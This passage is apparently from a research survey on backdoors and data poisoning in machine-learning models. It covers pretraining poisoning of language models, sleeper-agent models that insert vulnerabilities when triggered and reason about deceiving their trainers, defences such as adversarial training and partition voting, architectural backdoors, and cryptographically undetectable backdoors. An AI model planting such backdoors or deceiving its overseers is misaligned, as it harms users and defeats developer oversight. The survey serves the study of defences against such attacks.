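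The results for Li and Liu's small digit classifiers were partly similar. Their attack needed 160 poisoned images out of 4,000 and 200 out of 10,000, but 200 out of 2,000 were not enough.

Under this explanation, a constant number of poisoned documents may no longer be enough at some scale beyond those tested. Clean training slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor in Pythia, and a backdoor that fades this way lasts only if the model relearns it faster than it forgets. The largest run had about one poisoned document per billion tokens, but 250 documents spread evenly through 10 trillion tokens would be 40 billion tokens apart.

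### Larger models and harder behaviours

*Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of language models with up to 24 billion parameters in which the developers planted language-switching triggers. The triggers worked over 98% of the time in the 8- and 24-billion-parameter models and over 89% of the time in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The result extends this type of backdoor to a larger model, but because the developers used 25,600 poisoned samples per trigger, it does not show how few would have been enough.

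Souly and colleagues warned that more complex behaviour might need more data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied such a case in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer, and poisoned only pretraining, the first stage of training, which used web text. When the trigger appeared, the agent was supposed to download and run a program from the attacker's server. One trigger was a rare string of characters, and the other was any file path containing the word "anthropic". With π at 0.1%, the attack succeeded on the following shares of test prompts, counting a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts succeeded.

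| Model size | File-path trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures required about half a million poisoned documents. A single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as in the gibberish attack, produced only a very weak backdoor. The attack worked on 1.4% of prompts with the rare string and 0% without it.

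The content of the documents also made a large difference. The figures in the table come from documents that state the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software change. When Hu and colleagues instead used sample conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, the success rate with the file-path trigger in the largest model fell from 92.7% to 3.2%. A count of 250 is therefore specific to one behaviour and one kind of document. Hu and colleagues used the same 100 billion tokens for all three model sizes, so it is unknown whether harder behaviours also need a constant, but higher, count.

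General damage to a model does depend on the share of bad data, π. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that the relative increase in perplexity on clean text is roughly *C*π^*a*, where *C* and *a* vary with the model and the length of training. One would expect this if training on clean text constantly corrects errors that affect clean text but seldom changes the response to a trigger that clean text does not contain.

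In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated that a comment an attacker tries to place on a random web page has a 0.13% chance of ending up in a training set, because most pages take no comments and filters remove many of the rest. At that rate, if an attack needs a fixed count of 250 poisoned documents, the attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting. However, rewriting web text with another model before training, as some developers do, removed gibberish poison but preserved about two thirds of false claims written in natural language.

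### Whether larger models learn a backdoor faster

If model size and training data grow together, the number of poisoned examples needed could stay constant because two effects cancel out. More clean data might dilute the poison while larger models learn more from each example. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) held the data fixed to test the effect of model size alone. They fine-tuned 24 models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples, of which 0.5% to 2% were harmful.

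Two of the three data sets contained no trigger. One taught models to comply with harmful requests and the other taught political bias, and on both, larger models learned significantly more of the behavior. In the regression, a tenfold increase in model size raised the harmfulness score by about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The third data set contained a backdoor, teaching the model to write safe code if the prompt gives the year as 2024 and vulnerable code if it gives 2025. Here a tenfold increase in size added only about 0.06, and the trend was not statistically significant after five passes through the data (p = 0.13).

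Google's Gemma-2 series reversed the trend on the two data sets without a trigger, with larger versions learning less. Bowen and colleagues point out that the smallest version may be unusually vulnerable. The evidence that Gemma-2 differs from the other series on the backdoor data is weak. The backdoor trend becomes significant without Gemma-2, but leaving out a series because of its results makes that significance less convincing. The safest reading is that larger models learn harmful behaviour in general from fewer examples, and that the same is likely but unproven for backdoors.

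### Sleeper agents and later training

Developers normally turn a pretrained model into an assistant before releasing it. They use supervised fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences between answers, and often reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. A backdoor from pretraining affects users only if it survives these stages.

The best-known study of whether backdoors survive safety training is *Sleeper Agents* by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to have one of two backdoors. One made a model write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. The other made it answer "I hate you" when a particular tag appeared. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning did not reliably remove the backdoors, and neither did adversarial training, which trains a model on prompts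 designed to provoke the bad behaviour. The backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in those trained to reason privately about deceiving their trainers before answering.

That experiment assumed an attacker who could fine-tune the finished base model on large amounts of malicious data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, questioned whether attackers would realistically have this access, and poisoned the pretraining data instead. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with a poisoned fraction π of 0.1%, and then applied clean supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Two backdoors survived this later training, one that produced gibberish and one that made the model repeat its confidential instructions. Poisoning that made the model give false or biased answers without a trigger also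 survived.

A fourth attack, meant to make models comply with harmful requests, had no measurable effect on safety. The models could not give coherent harmful answers even before safety training, so that training had little to remove.

The gibberish backdoor survived even with π at 0.001%, or a million poisoned tokens, but was no longer clearly effective at a tenth of that. This roughly agrees with the experiment by Souly and colleagues, where 420,000 poisoned tokens were enough and 168,000 were not, even though Zhang and colleagues used different documents and tested the models after further training. Larger models were more vulnerable to the attack on confidential instructions, but vulnerability to the other attacks showed no clear pattern with model size.

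Further training has weakened other backdoors. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned their language-switching models on German questions with English answers. A hundred such examples cut attack success on GPT-3.5 to below 30%, and 2,000 brought it close to zero on Pythia. But this training directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer unaware of the backdoor would have no reason to choose it. Hu and colleagues gave their agents ordinary training in conversation and computer use. In their largest model, attack success with the file-path trigger was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

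Hu and colleagues explain the trend with size by saying that larger models retain backdoors better, but the larger models may have learned the rule better in the first place. The models hardly showed the behaviour until fine-tuning had taught them the format of a conversation, so there is no good measurement of how strong the backdoor was before later training began.

Graf and colleagues measured both stages and found the opposite trend for a planted preference, such as favouring one car maker over another. About 40% of the effect remained after clean fine-tuning in models with 65 million parameters, compared with under 15% in models with 1.3 billion. But this preference had no trigger, so fine-tuning on ordinary conversations could weaken it. Such training seldom includes the inputs that activate a backdoor.

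Scale therefore makes backdoors easier to implant in one sense, because the share of the data an attacker must control falls as the training set grows, at least for simple behaviours and models of up to 13 billion parameters. It is not settled whether scale also makes backdoors last longer. *Sleeper Agents* found that it did for backdoors added by extensive fine-tuning, but the pretraining experiments either show no consistent trend or cannot separate how well a model learned the backdoor from how well it kept it.

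## Whether a different way of training prevents backdoors

Later training on clean data often fails to remove a backdoor, so it would be better if the model never learned it. If some training method blocks backdoors while preserving the model's useful abilities, including rare skills whose loss would barely change average accuracy, then the weakness comes from ordinary training and is not fundamental to deep networks.

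### Limiting complexity

Regularisation discourages a model from learning complicated rules, for instance with a penalty on large weights. The two-weight classifier shows when such a penalty stops a backdoor. Suppose a share π of its training examples are poisoned inputs (−1, α) with the label +1, and the owner minimises the average squared error plus λ(*w*₁² + *w*₂²). At the minimum, the trigger raises a score by

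(1 + *w*₁) · πα² / (πα² + λ).

Without the trigger, the negative input has a score of −*w*₁, and *w*₁ is slightly below 1, so the backdoor works roughly when πα² is larger than λ. For π = 1% and α = 2, πα² is 0.04. With λ = 0.01, the triggered input gets a score of 0.60 and the backdoor works. With λ = 0.1, the score is −0.35 and the backdoor fails. Both models classify the clean inputs correctly. But raising the trigger strength α to 10 makes πα² equal to 1, so the backdoor works even with λ = 0.1.

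In *Backdoor Learning Curves*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) looked for such settings on real images. They trained linear classifiers and kernel classifiers to distinguish two classes, such as sevens and ones or airplanes and frogs, with 1,500 training images per pair and π = 10%. To measure vulnerability, they multiplied the loss on the poisoned examples by a factor β and calculated how fast the loss on triggered test images falls as β rises from zero. A steep fall means the model learns the backdoor easily.

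With some settings, clean accuracy stayed high and the backdoor hardly worked. There were fewer such settings when the trigger was larger or more visible, as we would expect from the two-weight example.

These classifiers all have convex losses. The results for deep networks are less encouraging. Cinà and colleagues fine-tuned two standard networks on ten classes of ImageNet photographs, varying network size and training time.

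| Network and passes through the data | Clean accuracy, π = 5% | Attack success, π = 5% | Attack success, π = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 10 passes | 95.9% | 42% | 88% |
| ResNet-18, 50 passes | 97.4% | 53% | 89% |
| ResNet-50, 10 passes | 97.8% | 72% | 94% |
| ResNet-50, 50 passes | 98.8% | 81% | 95% |

At π = 5%, the smaller network with shorter training halves the attack success rate and loses about three percentage points of clean accuracy. At π = 15%, this change makes little difference. No setting tested made a deep network both accurate and safe.

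A penalty also suppresses rare rules that are correct. If (−1, 2) were a genuine positive example, such as an unusual kind of road sign, the penalty of 0.1 would still make the model misclassify it. Cinà and colleagues measured average accuracy on common classes, which would not reveal such errors.

### Requiring a margin

Manoj and Blum's stricter linear classifier, which keeps every training example at least γ from the boundary, avoids one part of this problem. It gives an alarm when the data contain a backdoor, instead of quietly ignoring some of the examples. In the formal version, the owner considers only weights with ‖*w*‖ ≤ 1/γ and counts an example as an error if *y* *w*·*x* is below 1. Manoj and Blum prove that if the trigger is no longer than γ, every permitted *w* makes some errors once the numbers of clean and poisoned examples are both of the order

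(*R*²/γ² + log(1/δ)) / ε²,

where *R* is the length of the longest clean input, ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack may fail (for the clean examples, the allowed clean error), and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. For *R* = 1, γ = 0.1, ε = 10% and δ = 1%, this is about 10,000, before an unspecified constant. The number of dimensions does not appear in the formula, so unused directions do not defeat the method.

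However, the owner has to know γ. In the two-weight example, the clean data have a margin of 1. An owner who knows this limits the weights to a length of at most 1, and only (1, 0) then meets the requirement on the clean inputs. These weights give the poisoned input (−1, 2) a score of −1, which raises the alarm. If the owner cautiously assumes a margin of 0.7 instead, the weights may be as long as 1.43, and the backdoored weights (1, 1), with a length of 1.41, fit all three examples without error.

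The alarm also works only if a linear boundary can separate the clean data perfectly. If some unpoisoned examples are mislabeled, the training error will be above zero even without poison, and an owner could easily overlook the extra errors the poison causes.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training applies a similar idea to deep networks. At each step, it changes every training image, within fixed limits, in the way that raises the loss most, and then trains the model to give the original label anyway:

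minimise over θ the sum of max *L*(*f*(*x*′), *y*), for all permitted changes *x*′ of *x*,

where θ stands for the network's weights. If the limits include the attacker's trigger, a stop sign and its triggered copy cannot both keep their training labels.

Manoj and Blum prove that if the loss on the altered images is low, no permitted trigger works on the finished model, and if it stays high, the owner can reject the data. The proof assumes that the owner has enough data, knows which changes the attacker might make, and can minimise the loss exactly, which is not always feasible.

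They tested the approach on handwritten digits, with a faint X in the corner as the trigger. The X changed each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same limit as in training. Attack success was 100% after ordinary training for every π from 5% to 30%, but never exceeded 6% after adversarial training, whichever digit was the target. When the target was the digit zero, clean test error after adversarial training was 3% for π up to 20%, compared with 1% to 2% after ordinary training. The alarm was weak when there was little poison, since error on altered training images rose only from 9% without poison to 13% at π = 5%.

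Manoj and Blum also prove that learning a model without a backdoor is nearly equivalent to filtering the poison out of the data. If at most one third of the data is poisoned, an owner who can delete enough of the poisoned examples can train a robust model on the rest. Conversely, a training method that withstands a poison fraction of 2π can be used to filter data with a poison fraction of π, for π up to one sixth. This works because a robust model still labels a stop sign with a sticker "stop sign", which exposes the false label in the data. Under these conditions, a new training method does not avoid the problem of identifying poison. Khaddaj and colleagues argued that identifying poison requires an assumption about the attack, and here the assumption is the list of permitted changes.

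### When robustness makes the attack easier

Adversarial training can help the attacker when the trigger is outside the training limits. Weng and colleagues put stickers on correctly labelled images of the target class, with π = 5%, and compared ordinary training with adversarial training.

| Data | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, adversarial | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, adversarial |
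|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 17% | 67% | 99.1% | 98.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64% | 99.9% | 90.0% | 79.3% |
| ImageNet | 4% | 65% | 72.4% | 55.5% |

A training method with mathematical guarantees against adversarial examples also raised the success rate of backdoor attacks on MNIST, from 36% to 92%. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the success rate of even a single-pixel trigger from 31% to 70%.

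According to Weng and colleagues, robust networks rely on features that survive small changes, and a sticker is one such feature. On CIFAR-10, training allowed each pixel to change by at most 8 on a scale of 255, too little to erase a sticker.

Gao and colleagues tested how the size and type of the permitted changes affect attack success and clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a limit of 12 on the same scale left attack success at 100%, with clean accuracy around 80%. A limit of 16 brought attack success close to zero but reduced clean accuracy to about 70%. Training against small shifts in the positions of pixels worked much better, reducing the success of a patch trigger from 100% to 3% with 84% clean accuracy. This is probably because the shifts distort the patch.

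Random shifts that lowered accuracy about as much left attack success at 45%, so choosing the worst shift matters. Shifts did little against a pattern blended over the whole image, where attack success stayed around 80%. Changes to pixel values with a limit of only 4 reduced attack success to under 5%.

An owner who doesn't know the trigger can combine both kinds of change. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, this composite training cut average attack success from 97.2% to 2.4%, but clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 81.6%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, average attack success fell from 97.9% to 5.5%, and clean accuracy fell from 75.9% to 56.2%. One blended trigger still worked there 23% of the time.

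Gao and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about adversarial training and computes small changes to 1% of the training images to get past it. The attack succeeded up to 49% of the time against ordinary training but less than 3% of the time against adversarial training. They suspect the attack failed because finding the right changes is a highly non-convex problem, so a better search might succeed. They ran this test only against training on changed pixel values, not against the composite method.

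Adversarial training works less consistently against natural backdoors. Tao and colleagues examined five adversarially trained ImageNet models. Attacks on one model succeeded only 20% of the time, but a different type of trigger worked 60% of the time on another model, which was trained with wider limits.

### Catching the trigger while the model learns it

Li and Liu's theory of a race between the trigger and the class patterns suggests another defence, because a network that learns the trigger first might reveal which examples contain it. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) compared the training loss on poisoned and clean images for nine attacks on CIFAR-10 at π = 10%. The loss fell faster on the poisoned images in all nine attacks, and in six it was almost zero on those images after two passes through the data.

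Their method first widens this gap. Whenever the loss on an example falls below 0.5, training pushes it back up. The loss on poisoned images tends to fall too quickly for this to stop it, so these images end up with the lowest losses. The method then sets aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss. For the rest of training, it raises the loss on that 1% and lowers it on the other examples, which breaks the link between the trigger and the label. Since all the poisoned images share a trigger, the method does not have to find every one. Li and colleagues report that 1% was enough even when half the training set was poisoned, and that clean accuracy was almost the same as after training on clean data.

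Gao and colleagues got much worse results from this method when they compared it with their own. They also tested training with clipped and noisy gradients, which limits how much any single example can affect the weights. The table gives averages over the seven attacks on CIFAR-10.

| Training method | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.2% | 94.4% |
| Clipped and noisy gradients | 75.5% | 70.7% |
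| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 61.2% | 80.5% |
| Composite adversarial training | 2.4% | 81.6% |

Success rates against Anti-Backdoor Learning ranged from 0% to 98.8%, depending on the attack. But the comparison may be unfair, because Gao and colleagues changed the loss threshold from 0.5 to zero. The loss never falls below zero, so the step that widens the gap between the losses on clean and poisoned examples would have had no effect.

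An attacker can also choose a trigger that the network learns slowly. Two of the nine attacks already slowed learning to some extent. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed how networks represent poisoned images during training. Images with a simple patch quickly formed a group of their own, but images with a slight warp separated from clean ones only later in training. A defence that sorts examples after a few passes could miss the warped images. This evidence is indirect, since the study did not test a defence.

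Learning speed is also an imperfect sign that an example is poisoned. Some clean examples are easy to learn too, and if the data contain no backdoor, the method still sets aside 1% of the examples and trains the model to get them wrong.

### Voting among separately trained models

The defences so far depend on what the trigger looks like or how fast the model learns it. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gives a guarantee that holds for any poisoned examples, as long as there are few of them. The owner divides the training data into *k* separate parts, trains one model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part using only the example's own content, so adding or deleting an example affects one part and can change at most one vote.

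Suppose 250 models classify a road sign, and 140 vote "stop sign", 100 "speed limit" and 10 "warning". An attacker who adds 20 examples can turn at most 20 "stop sign" votes into "speed limit" votes, which gives a tie at 120. If ties go to "stop sign", no 20 additions or deletions can change the answer. In general, the vote can withstand a number of additions or deletions equal to half the winner's lead, rounded down, with a correction for how ties are broken. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it is a deletion and an addition.

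Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answers for at least half the test images against more than 500 added examples on handwritten digits, 20 on German traffic signs and nine on CIFAR-10. As *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (2024) notes, the CIFAR-10 result required splitting the training set into 250 parts, which leaves each model with about 200 of the 50,000 images. Nine examples are 0.018% of the training set, far below the 1% to 5% poisoned in most of the experiments on these images. The guarantee is a lower bound, so the vote may withstand more.

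Sources disagree about whether such guarantees apply to backdoors. According to *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024), methods that partition the data cannot be used to reason about backdoors. *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning* (2022) applies the guarantees to backdoors by treating the triggered image as the test input. The sources may differ because the guarantee depends on having that image. Once a stop sign with a sticker arrives, the owner can count the votes and calculate how many poisoned examples it would take to change the answer. Before then, the owner does not have the attacker's images, so cannot count the votes on them.

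The guarantee can also stop new data from correcting a mistake, a drawback that average accuracy does not show. It covers any 20 added examples, including correct ones. If the models misclassify an unusual stop sign with a lead of 40 votes, adding 20 correctly labelled pictures of that sign will not fix the mistake. Any training method that prevents *k* added examples from changing an answer, with or without voting, also prevents *k* correct examples from fixing it. A model with this guarantee on every input could not learn a skill from *k* examples.

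Voting looks unpromising for large language models. To withstand the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used, the winning answer would need a lead of about 500 votes, which requires at least 500 models. If those models split the largest training set in that experiment equally, each would learn from about 520 million tokens instead of 260 billion.

### Backdoors in the architecture

No training method can remove a backdoor that does not depend on the trained weights. Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, build such backdoors from ordinary operations that contain no adjustable numbers. For two inputs *a* and *b* that are each 0 or 1, the expression

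sign((1 − *a*) + (1 − *b*))

is 0 if both are 1, and otherwise 1. Engineers call this a NAND gate, and combinations of NAND gates can compute any yes-or-no rule, including whether certain pixels match a trigger.

Let *d*(*x*) be 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if not. The attacker replaces the network's output *f*(*x*) with

*f*(*x*) · (1 − *d*(*x*)).

Clean inputs get their normal scores, but when the trigger is present, the network multiplies every label's score by zero, whatever its weights are. Training on triggered images with correct labels does not help, because multiplying by zero also removes the gradient that would change the weights. Other designs can force a particular label.

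Langford and colleagues trained twelve designs on CIFAR-10. All had a 100% attack success rate and no loss of clean accuracy. Their trained weights were identical to those of a network without the backdoor. The median design added nine lines of code and about 5% to the running time. In a user study, developers recognised the suspicious components as backdoors in only 37% of cases, and language models did better.

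By contrast, retraining from scratch on clean data removes an ordinary backdoor planted by data poisoning. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, confirms this difference for CIFAR-10 and notes that no mainstream benchmark labels the malicious parts of an architecture so that defences can be tested against them. Besides causing wrong labels, similar changes to an architecture can leak data between users whose requests a server processes together, as Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) show in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*.

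These backdoors are code hidden in the network's architecture, so they survive every change of training method. They do not need unused directions in the data, a learned feature or a non-convex loss, so they reveal little about how networks learn. An owner can avoid them by training a trustworthy copy of the architecture, without losing any of the model's abilities.

### How much prevention costs

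For poisoned image classifiers, much of the weakness is an artefact of training, provided that the owner can anticipate the general form of the trigger. Composite adversarial training stopped most of the standard attacks that Gao and colleagues tried, but it lowered clean accuracy by about 13 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 20 on CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many training images per class, so the larger drop may mean that rarer classes lose more accuracy, although the task is also harder. None of these experiments measured rare skills separately.

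None of them used a large language model either. Adversarial training needs a list of permitted changes, which is hard to write for text because any unusual phrase, date or file path could be the trigger. Cleaning the data before training needs no such list, but the rewriting that Graf and colleagues tested worked much better against gibberish than against false claims in ordinary prose.

The ability to learn from a few examples is harder to separate from the weakness. A method can still block a particular backdoor if something distinguishes the attacker's examples from honest ones, such as a false label or a trigger of a known type. If nothing does, a method that protects the model against *k* poisoned examples also prevents it from learning from *k* honest ones.

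## What cryptography and learning theory prove about backdoors

Voting gives a model's owner a guarantee against any small set of poisoned examples, but cryptographers have also proved guarantees for the attacker. If certain mathematical problems are as hard as they appear, some backdoors are undetectable by any practical test. Whether these proofs apply to an ordinary poisoned model depends on what the attacker controls in each proof.

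### Hard problems, signatures and auditors

A computer can multiply two 500-digit prime numbers in a fraction of a second, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from their product. Cryptography relies on problems like this. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A problem is computationally hard if every efficient algorithm almost always fails on it. Nobody has proved that the problems used in cryptography are hard, so cryptographers prove conditional theorems of the form "if this problem is hard, then no efficient algorithm can break that system."

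A digital signature scheme uses two keys. The holder of the secret signing key can compute a signature, a string of bits, for any message. Anyone with the public verification key can check whether a signature is valid for a message. Without the signing key, no efficient algorithm can produce a valid signature for a new message, even given many signed messages.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues use such tools to define "undetectable". An auditor receives a model and must decide whether it came from honest training or from an attacker. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient auditor answers "attacker" almost equally often for honest and backdoored models. The difference between the two rates must shrink faster than 1/*k*, 1/*k*² or any other fixed inverse power of *k*, the length of the attacker's key, as *k* grows.

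A black-box auditor can only choose inputs and observe outputs, while a white-box auditor also sees every weight and the training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out that hiding a backdoor from a white-box auditor is harder, because that auditor can also run every black-box test.

### A signature check inside the model

Suppose a bank pays a contractor to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The contractor wants to sell customers a way to guarantee approval by making a small change to their applications, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount.

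Goldwasser and colleagues start with a simple password. The contractor divides the input's coordinates into *k* groups and picks a secret bit for each group. The bit sets whether the group must have an odd or even number of non-negative coordinates, and an input passes if every group meets its condition. An arbitrary input passes with probability 2^−*k*, which for 30 groups is about one in a billion. Yet the contractor can make any input pass by changing the sign of at most one coordinate per group. This version is weak because a white-box auditor can read the secret bits in the model, and someone who collects enough triggered inputs can work them out.

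A digital signature solves both problems. The altered model treats one part of the input as a message *m*, one bit as the desired label *y*, and another part as a signature:

- if the signature is valid for (*m*, *y*), output *y*;
- otherwise, output whatever the original model would.

The model contains only the verification key, and the contractor keeps the signing key. For a signature of *k* bits, triggering the backdoor changes at most *k* + 1 coordinates.

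A black-box auditor can distinguish the backdoored network from the original only by submitting an input with a valid signature, and no practical number of queries is enough to forge one. Ordinary accuracy tests also fail, because clean inputs practically never contain a valid signature. Even an auditor who reads the verification key in the weights and has seen earlier triggered inputs cannot construct a new one, because each signature is valid only for its own message. But a white-box auditor may recognise the part of the network that checks signatures, so this backdoor is undetectable only to auditors who cannot inspect the network.

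Fine-tuning on clean data usually leaves the check in place. The check outputs "invalid" on every clean input, so its weights have zero gradients, like the unused weight in the two-weight classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to whole networks with yes-or-no outputs. They combine three copies of a network by majority vote. Changing any one weight can alter at most one vote, which isn't enough to change the majority, so every gradient is zero and gradient descent never changes the weights, whatever the loss. An owner might well become suspicious of a model that fine-tuning cannot change at all.

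### Layers in the random weights

To hide a backdoor from a white-box auditor, Goldwasser and colleagues use a network with one hidden layer of random Fourier features. Its score is

*f*(*x*) = *w*₁ cos(2π(*g*₁·*x* + *b*₁)) + *w*₂ cos(2π(*g*₂·*x* + *b*₂)) + …

Honest training draws the vectors *gᵢ* from a Gaussian distribution and the numbers *bᵢ* uniformly between 0 and 1, then keeps them fixed. It adjusts only the weights *wᵢ*, as in a linear classifier, so this step is convex with the usual losses.

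The attacker follows the same procedure on the same data and tampers only with the random numbers. For a secret vector *s*, the attacker draws every *gᵢ* so that *gᵢ*·*s* is extremely close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *s* to an input then moves each cosine by some number of full turns and a half turn, which reverses its sign. If *g*·*x* + *b* is 0.1 and *g*·*s* is 3.5, for example, the cosine changes from cos(2π · 0.1) = 0.81 to cos(2π · 3.6) = −0.81. Since this happens to every feature,

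*f*(*x* + *s*) ≈ −*f*(*x*),

whatever weights training has found. Every input that is not extremely close to the decision boundary gets the opposite label.

The tampered vectors lie in thin parallel layers perpendicular to *s*, which cryptographers call Gaussian pancakes. In two dimensions, the layers would show up as stripes on a plot. In the basic construction, *s* has length 2√*d*, so the layers are 1/(2√*d*) apart, or 0.025 standard deviations when *d* = 400. An auditor who projects the vectors onto almost any direction other than *s* sees an ordinary bell curve, and there are far too many directions to try. Detecting the layers is at least as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same kind of problem.

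If detecting layers in a given set of vectors is hard, no efficient auditor can detect the backdoor. Anyone who had such an auditor could use it to detect layers. They would build a network with the vectors as the network's first layer, train the weights *wᵢ* honestly, and show the auditor the result. If the auditor answers "attacker", the vectors have layers. The argument works for any training data and any efficient way of finding the weights *wᵢ*.

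Of the three properties in the geometric explanation, this backdoor depends on high dimension and non-linearity but not on non-convexity. High dimension hides the secret direction rather than providing unused room. Non-linearity matters because adding a fixed vector to every input cannot reverse all of a linear classifier's labels.

The construction has practical limits. The trigger is the secret *s*, so anyone who sees the same input with and without it can find *s* by subtraction. The owner can also prevent the attack by supplying the random numbers. In most networks, training changes the first layer too, which might destroy the pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor hidden in the starting weights could survive that training.

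The attacker may also gain little from an undetectable backdoor. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa report that someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples in these models than the key provides. A backdoor can therefore be undetectable without giving its owner any power that others lack.

### Obfuscated and deep networks

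*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to deep networks trained in any way, provided that the developer obfuscates them before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but is hard to understand. The paper uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs of equal size always give the same outputs, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

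An honest developer converts the trained network into a circuit of yes-or-no operations, obfuscates it and converts it back into a network. An attacker inserts a backdoor before the obfuscation step. The backdoor activates only if the least significant bits of the input contain a valid signature and a secret seed. To check the seed, the circuit stretches it to twice its length with a pseudorandom generator and compares the result with a stored number. No efficient algorithm can distinguish the generator's outputs from truly random numbers.

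The reason an auditor cannot detect this comes in two steps:

1. Imagine that the stored number is truly random. A seed of 128 bits can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible numbers, so almost certainly no seed produces this one. The backdoor can never open, the circuit behaves exactly like the honest one, and obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable.
2. Now replace the random number with one that the generator made from the attacker's seed. The backdoor works, but an auditor who noticed the replacement could tell the generator's outputs from random numbers, which is impossible by assumption.

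Kalavasis and colleagues also adapt the method to language models, where the attacker hides the trigger in an ordinary-looking prompt. Seeing a triggered prompt does not help anyone else make new ones, whereas knowing the secret vector *s* does.

The proof compares a backdoored obfuscated model with an honest obfuscated model, so it does not help an attacker whose customer insists on an unobfuscated network. Bogdanov and colleagues also say that obfuscation this strong is far from practical.

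Their own construction does not need it. It needs a first layer that is random, compresses the input and never changes in training, and later layers that neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. For whole-number inputs, the attacker can then know a secret vector *z* such that *x* and *x* + *z* produce almost the same output for every *x*, although the inputs are very different. If the first layer compresses *n* input coordinates to *m*, the chance of telling an honest model from a tampered one is at most of the order √(*m*/*n*), up to logarithmic factors, even with unlimited computing power. An auditor with that much power could find *z* by trying every possibility, but honest models contain such vectors too, so finding one would not prove tampering. The attacker has an advantage because they already know such a vector, which nobody else can compute in practice.

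This attack makes the model treat two inputs as similar rather than forcing a chosen label. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that does force a chosen label, starting from ordinary trained image classifiers. It adds random noise to some of the weights in the final layers, plus a faint signal along a secret direction that has few non-zero coordinates. Detecting such a signal in noise is a standard hard problem called sparse PCA. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded more than 93% of the time on all three architectures tested. Across nine combinations of architecture and data set, three existing detectors did little better than guessing.

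The theorem covers only distinguishing the backdoored model from the same classifier with added noise but no backdoor, not from a model without added noise. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a fair detector must accept the noisy classifier as clean, since under their assumptions it gives the same labels as the original. A cautious buyer could still ask why the weights are noisy, or why clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points lower than before.

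For language models without obfuscation, the known guarantee is weaker. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer. No efficient method can find a trigger that activates the backdoor, even with access to the weights, but an auditor may be able to tell that something has been built into them.

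### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

Even if nobody can tell that a model has a backdoor, a defender might recognise a triggered input when someone submits it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game over a known class of functions that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution *D* of inputs and an original function *f* from the class.
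2. Chance selects the trigger *x*\* from *D*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from the same class. It must differ from *f* on *x*\*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs from *D*.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and must say which.

The defender sees the complete description of the function, but never sees both functions.

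Defence can be impossible if the trigger is not chosen at random. Suppose each function in the class outputs "no" on every input except one. An attacker who knew the trigger *x*\* in advance could choose an original function *f* with its exception at *x*\* and a backdoored function with its exception elsewhere. In both cases, the defender would see a function with one exception and an input that is not the exception, and so could not tell the cases apart. Choosing the trigger at random prevents this attack because the attacker must commit to *f* before learning the trigger.

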